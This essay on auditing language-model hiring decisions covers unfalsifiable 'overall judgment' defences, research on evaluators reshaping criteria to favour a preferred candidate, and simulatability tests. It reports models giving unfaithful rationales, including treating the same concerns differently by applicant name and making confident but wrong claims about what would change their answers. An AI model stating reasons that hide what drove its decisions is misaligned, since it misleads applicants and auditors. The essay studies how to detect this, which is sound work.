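The employer applies one cutoff to everyone and prefers neither group. But an audit would find a bias towards the more variable group if the résumés were weak, and against it if they were strong.

The published version of *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* offers a correction for audits that also vary the applicants' qualifications. In the table, improving the résumé by 2 points moves the first group by two standard deviations and the second by one. If qualifications count equally for both groups, the second group's spread is twice as large. Doubling the second group's results, measured in standard deviations, removes the gap. But the correction depends on the assumption that qualifications count equally.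 In the newspaper experiment, better résumés helped applicants with Black-sounding names less, which could mean that their spread was wider or that employers gave them less credit for the same qualifications.

A language model never meets the applicant, but it might infer unstated qualities from a name, or its scores might be noisier for some names than for others. The objection matters less for checking Ana's rationale than it does in economics. If her acceptance rate over many runs changes with her name, the name affected the decision and the rationale left it out, whether the name changed her average score or only widened the spread of her scores.

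The objection does matter if the auditor also claims that the model prefers men. Ana's score of 5.5 is below the cutoff, so noisier scores under a man's name would help her, while the same noise would hurt someone who scores 6.5. The auditor should test applicants on both sides of the cutoff before saying which group the model favours.

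## When does an appeal to overall judgment become impossible to test?

A claim is testable only if some possible set of decisions would contradict it. An employer can answer any mismatch by saying that the model weighed everything together. This answer is correct for Ana and Ben, but the employer could have given it even if the model had accepted Ana and rejected Ben, or had chosen between them by a coin toss.

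### A rule for every file

Suppose each applicant either has or lacks four strengths: skill, experience, writing and references. That makes 16 possible profiles, and $2^{16}$ = 65,536 ways to accept some and reject the rest. If the criteria can interact in any way at all, the score is

$$b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk}x_jx_k + \sum_{j<k<l} b_{jkl}x_jx_kx_l + b_{1234}\,x_1x_2x_3x_4,$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if the applicant has strength $j$ and 0 if not. The formula has 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 16 coefficients, one for each profile. We can choose $b_0$ to give the applicant with no strengths any score we like. Then we choose each $b_j$ to do the same for the applicant whose only strength is $j$, and carry on through the pairs, the triples and the applicant with all four. Each new coefficient leaves the scores we have already fixed alone. So some rule fits every one of the 65,536 patterns, including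 those a coin would produce.

Finer scores don't change this, because a rule can list every profile with its decision. The claim excludes some patterns of decisions only when the employer limits which rules are allowed.

| What the employer claims about the model | Patterns allowed | What the claim forbids |
|---|---|---|
| It weighs everything together, in any way | 65,536 | Nothing, if no two applicants have the same profile |
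| It never penalises an improvement | 168 | Rejecting someone who has every strength of an accepted applicant and one more |
| It also adds up a separate amount for each criterion | 150 | In addition, accepting "skill and experience" and "writing and references" but rejecting "skill and writing" and "experience and references" |
| It uses weights and a cutoff declared in advance | 1 | Any decision that differs from the formula's |

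As the second row shows, an employer who says only whether each criterion counts for or against an applicant, without giving any weights, rules out all but one in 390 patterns. Also requiring the criteria to combine by addition rules out only 18 more.

These counts assume that the auditor sees a decision on every profile, but real files cover far fewer. A file of 20 applicants judged on ten independent criteria contains 190 pairs, but the expected number in which one applicant beats the other on every criterion is only about 0.4. Most such files contain no such pair, so no set of decisions in them could break a promise never to penalise improvement.

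Explaining decisions with a weighted sum can be just as impossible to test. Suppose ten applicants each have one strength, all different. The employer can fit any of the 1,024 possible patterns of decisions by giving weight to the strengths of the people it accepted and none to the others. The formula is simple, but the employer chose the weights after seeing who got in.

### Choosing weights to suit the candidate

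*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions, covering gender and race. Participants inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. The researchers argue that this lets people judge by social category while appearing unbiased, even to themselves.

*Implicit Bias and Anti-Discrimination Policy*, by Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, describes an experiment in which some participants saw a man with more education and a woman with more work experience, while others saw the qualifications reversed. Participants tended to prefer the man in both versions, and they listed whichever qualification he had more of as the most important criterion.

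Any one of those explanations would satisfy a listener who heard it alone. The swap is what exposes the pattern. If one file is ahead by $a$ on education and the other by $b$ on experience, a fixed weighted sum picks the first when

$$w_{\text{education}} \times a > w_{\text{experience}} \times b.$$

Swapping the names doesn't change this inequality, so each participant should prefer the same file whichever name is on it. Participants may have different weights, but if gender has no effect, the shares choosing the man in the two versions should add up to about 100%. If they were 70% and 60%, say, the extra 30 points would be the effect of gender, and no mixture of fixed weights could explain it. According to Gawronski and colleagues, a 2002 study of racial discrimination by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner found a similar pattern.

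*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reports the best-known version, in which people assessed men and women for jobs such as police chief. Participants changed their view of what the job required, such as toughness or communication skills, to match the man's credentials, rather than seeing the man and the woman as having different strengths. Those who thought themselves most objective showed the most bias. When participants committed to the criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

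That result hasn't held up well. The original experiments were small, and in 2020 Tierney, Hardy, Uhlmann and colleagues repeated the main design with a much larger sample. They report in *Creative destruction in science* that male evaluators slightly favoured the woman, by 0.13 standard deviations, and that female evaluators had almost no preference (0.02 towards the man). Of 194 researchers who had forecast the outcome, 184 expected male evaluators to favour the man. Overall, the candidate's gender had no effect on the criteria participants endorsed.

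Participants who rated themselves as highly objective chose criteria that favoured the woman. So people may still choose criteria to suit the candidate they prefer, even if the preference has changed. This finding deserves less confidence than the overall result because it comes from a subgroup.

The replication didn't repeat the experiment on committing to criteria in advance. The nearest test Tierney and colleagues describe is Ebersole (2019), which used evidence on child care. Some participants were asked which research method they trusted more, random assignment or statistical matching, before they learned whether studies using each method favoured home care or day care. Participants who hadn't committed dismissed the method whose results contradicted their beliefs, but this bias disappeared among those who had. Commitment may plausibly help with applicants too, but the direct evidence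 is one small experiment on a bias that didn't appear in a larger study.

Lawyers may do the same with jurors. In experiments by Sommers and Norton (2007), summarised by Gawronski and colleagues, race affected which potential jurors advanced law students and practising attorneys struck, but the participants never mentioned race in their justifications. The prosecutors in *Miller-El* also gave reasons that each sounded neutral on their own.

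### Do language models move their weights?

The same résumé won an interview for Tamika Williams but not for Todd Baker, and Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same concerns as minor for Williams and decisive for Baker. This could reflect the same habit or, as explained in the last section, ordinary noise. An auditor has to estimate the weights for each group to find out whether they shift.

Hoffmann and colleagues did this for Gemini 2.0 Flash and found only tiny shifts, which is some reassurance about one model. However, Gemini scored invented freelancers one at a time, whereas people in these experiments shifted their criteria while choosing between candidates.

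The importance a model gives each qualification can shift with the set of candidates, even when gender and race play no part. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested the *decoy effect*, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. The jobs had two equally important requirements, such as years of frontend and of backend development. Suppose Hal has 7 years of frontend work and 3 of backend, and Ida has 3 and 7. A decoy candidate with 6 and 2 is worse than Hal on both but better than Ida on frontend. If a model scores each candidate by a fixed formula, adding the decoy can't change how Hal compares with Ida. A model that switches to Hal when the decoy appears, and explains that frontend experience matters more, has fitted the criterion to the choice. The models in that study are old, so newer ones may behave differently.

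Nobody seems to have published the full swap check on a language model, recording both its choices and the criterion it calls most important. The check would take few resources. An auditor would submit Hal and Ida's files many times in each order, both with the original names and with the names exchanged, and count how often the stated criterion follows the name instead of the file.

### The case for overall judgment

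Employers have good reason to resist formulas, because merit may depend on combinations of factors that nobody can list beforehand. The firm with the old accounting system would have been foolish to ignore the temp who already knew it, but no list of criteria written in advance would have included "has temped here".

A short rationale also cannot contain every trade-off. Ten criteria make 45 pairs to compare, even before considering how far apart the applicants are on each criterion. A rationale that mentions only an applicant's limited experience leaves out nearly all of this, but it has to be short for Ana to read it.

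Even when the criteria and their weights are fixed in advance, the scores can still be biased. Gawronski and colleagues imagine a manager who decides to promote assertive, confident people with leadership potential. Mark and Maria both get angry with someone who missed a deadline. The manager sees Mark as assertive and Maria as volatile, then applies the criteria consistently to both. A language model that turns prose CVs into scores could have the same problem, and an auditor would need matched pairs to detect it.

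An employer may be unable to write its policy down, but others may still be able to test it. An experienced judge of applicants who can't state a formula can still decide the same case the same way twice and say whether a particular change would have altered the result.

### What would count as an answer

The employer can make an overall judgment testable without reducing it to a formula. The least demanding step is to declare, before seeing the applicants, the criteria and whether each counts for or against an applicant. As the table showed, this alone excludes most patterns when the file is full enough. It also lets the auditor look for dominance violations and stops the employer from adding a criterion later to excuse a mismatch.

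An employer needs some leeway to consider an unexpected strength, such as the temp's knowledge of the system. It could record each exception at the time and apply it to later applicants too. This keeps the policy flexible, but the policy becomes less useful as exceptions accumulate. Tierney and colleagues recall the philosopher Imre Lakatos's point that a theory can survive refutation by acquiring exceptions and qualifications, until it has so many that it is no longer useful. A hiring policy that adds an exception for every awkward case has reached that stage.

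A stated reason is also easier to test if it names which factor outweighed which, especially for acceptances. "Accepted for strong skill, which made up for limited experience" implies a prediction about Ben. If his skill falls from 9 to 7, the original formula scores him 5.6 and rejects him, while the model that looks only at skill, with a cutoff of 7, still accepts him. "Strong overall application" doesn't imply anything about how a change in his skill or experience would affect the decision, so either model could give it as a reason.

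The most informative addition to the rationale is the change that would reverse the decision. For example, the auditor can use a repair test and a control edit to check the claim "With an experience score of 5, she would have been accepted." If the model accepts Ana at 5, the rationale has passed a test it could have failed, even if nobody knows the rest of the policy.

Such statements may be inaccurate, though. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied models that researchers had trained to explain their own behaviour, and found that their confident, specific claims about what would change their answers were often wrong. An employer should therefore run the altered application before sending the claim to Ana. A vague rationale would have been safer for the employer, but only because nobody could have shown that it was wrong.

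### Helping a reader predict

An auditor can judge all these additions by whether the rationale helps someone predict the model's decisions about other applicants. Researchers call this *simulatability*. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits Hase and Bansal (2020) with separating two versions. In *forward simulation*, a reader gets an input and the explanation and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the reader sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. Counterfactual simulation suits an auditor better, because a reader of Ana's rationale already knows the model rejected her.

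The reader also has to make predictions without the rationale, since common sense alone suggests that more experience helps. Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement with what they call *normalized simulatability gain*. In effect, it is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions. If readers get 70% right without the rationale and 79% with it, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. "We weighed everything" would leave them at 70%, for a gain of zero. On this measure, a vague rationale simply scores badly, where a search for contradictions would have let it through.

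Explanations did improve predictions in their study (see the first section). They also found that models benefit from privileged access to self-knowledge, which suggests the explanations contained information an outside observer wouldn't have.

*Would this change your answer?* found much less benefit from explanations. Five predictor models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, tried to predict how two Qwen models would behave. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions. After training, the explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because the strong ones relied on false details.

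Both results may be right. Mayne and colleagues used questions built from datasets, such as one on heart disease, in which a few recorded features determine each case. *Would this change your answer?* looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Routine screening on clear criteria is probably closer to the dataset questions. Cases that prompt an audit, such as Cal's unexpected acceptance, look more like the unusual behaviour and mistakes, so rationales may be least helpful in those cases, even though auditors need them most there.

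The kind of explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares rationales that models write themselves with *feature attributions* put into words, which state how much each feature counted. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, this line of work found that rationales containing the model's reasoning were substantially better guides to its behaviour. This is mildly encouraging for employers who prefer explaining their decisions to publishing weights.

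A language model used as the reader may bypass the explanation, which is the subject of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, according to its subtitle. The model could decide for itself whether to accept the new applicant, and do well merely because it resembles the screener. One control is to give it a rationale written for somebody else and check that its accuracy falls. People can also serve as readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both human users and model judges, who made predictions in two phases to test whether seeing the explanation helped.

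A false reason can pass this test if the applicants are chosen carelessly. Suppose the skill-only model accepts the top half of a pool in which skill and experience have a correlation of 0.9. It rejects 86% of the applicants with below-average experience, compared with 50% if skill and experience were unrelated. A reader who believes the stated reason "limited experience" will predict these decisions well, although experience has no effect on them. The auditor should choose new applicants whose skill and experience differ, such as skilled beginners and experienced people with modest skill.

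### Who has to explain a mismatch?

If the auditor always has to prove that a rationale is false, the employer can win by saying as little as possible. An outside auditor may also lack the model, the prompt and the logs, while the employer has all three and can run a repaired version of Ana's application a hundred times in an afternoon.

But an employer shouldn't have to answer for every mismatch, because even a model that follows one rule without error produces many pairs that look contradictory. It makes more sense for the auditor to first show a result that the declared criteria don't readily explain. Ben's case doesn't qualify, because his skill score of 9 is on file. An acceptance that the fitted weights made very unlikely would qualify, and so would 17 acceptances in a group where the weights predicted 9.

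At that point the employer should have to give an explanation that could turn out to be wrong. It might name a declared strength that made the difference, or rerun the applications to show that chance was responsible. "Overall judgment" is not yet such an explanation. Asking the model why it accepted Cal isn't enough either, because the answer is another rationale that needs testing. The employer's sincerity is also weak evidence if people can bend their criteria while feeling objective.

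This demand is fair partly because employers who take the risk can gain from it. Tierney and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Meehl's view that a theory earns support by surviving dangerous tests. In the example with 16 profiles, we can assume that each claim makes every pattern of decisions it allows equally likely. If the employer declares that improvements never hurt an applicant and the decisions are consistent with this, those decisions are 390 times as probable under that claim as under "anything goes". An employer who never says what its model won't do can't gain this support, however well the model behaves.

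If the employer has no explanation, the rationale is unsupported but not necessarily false, because the mistake may have been accepting Cal. Ana would still have good grounds to ask for a new decision. If the vendor has since replaced the model, it may be impossible to find out whether the reason she was given was true, and the auditor should report that instead of calling the reason unfaithful.
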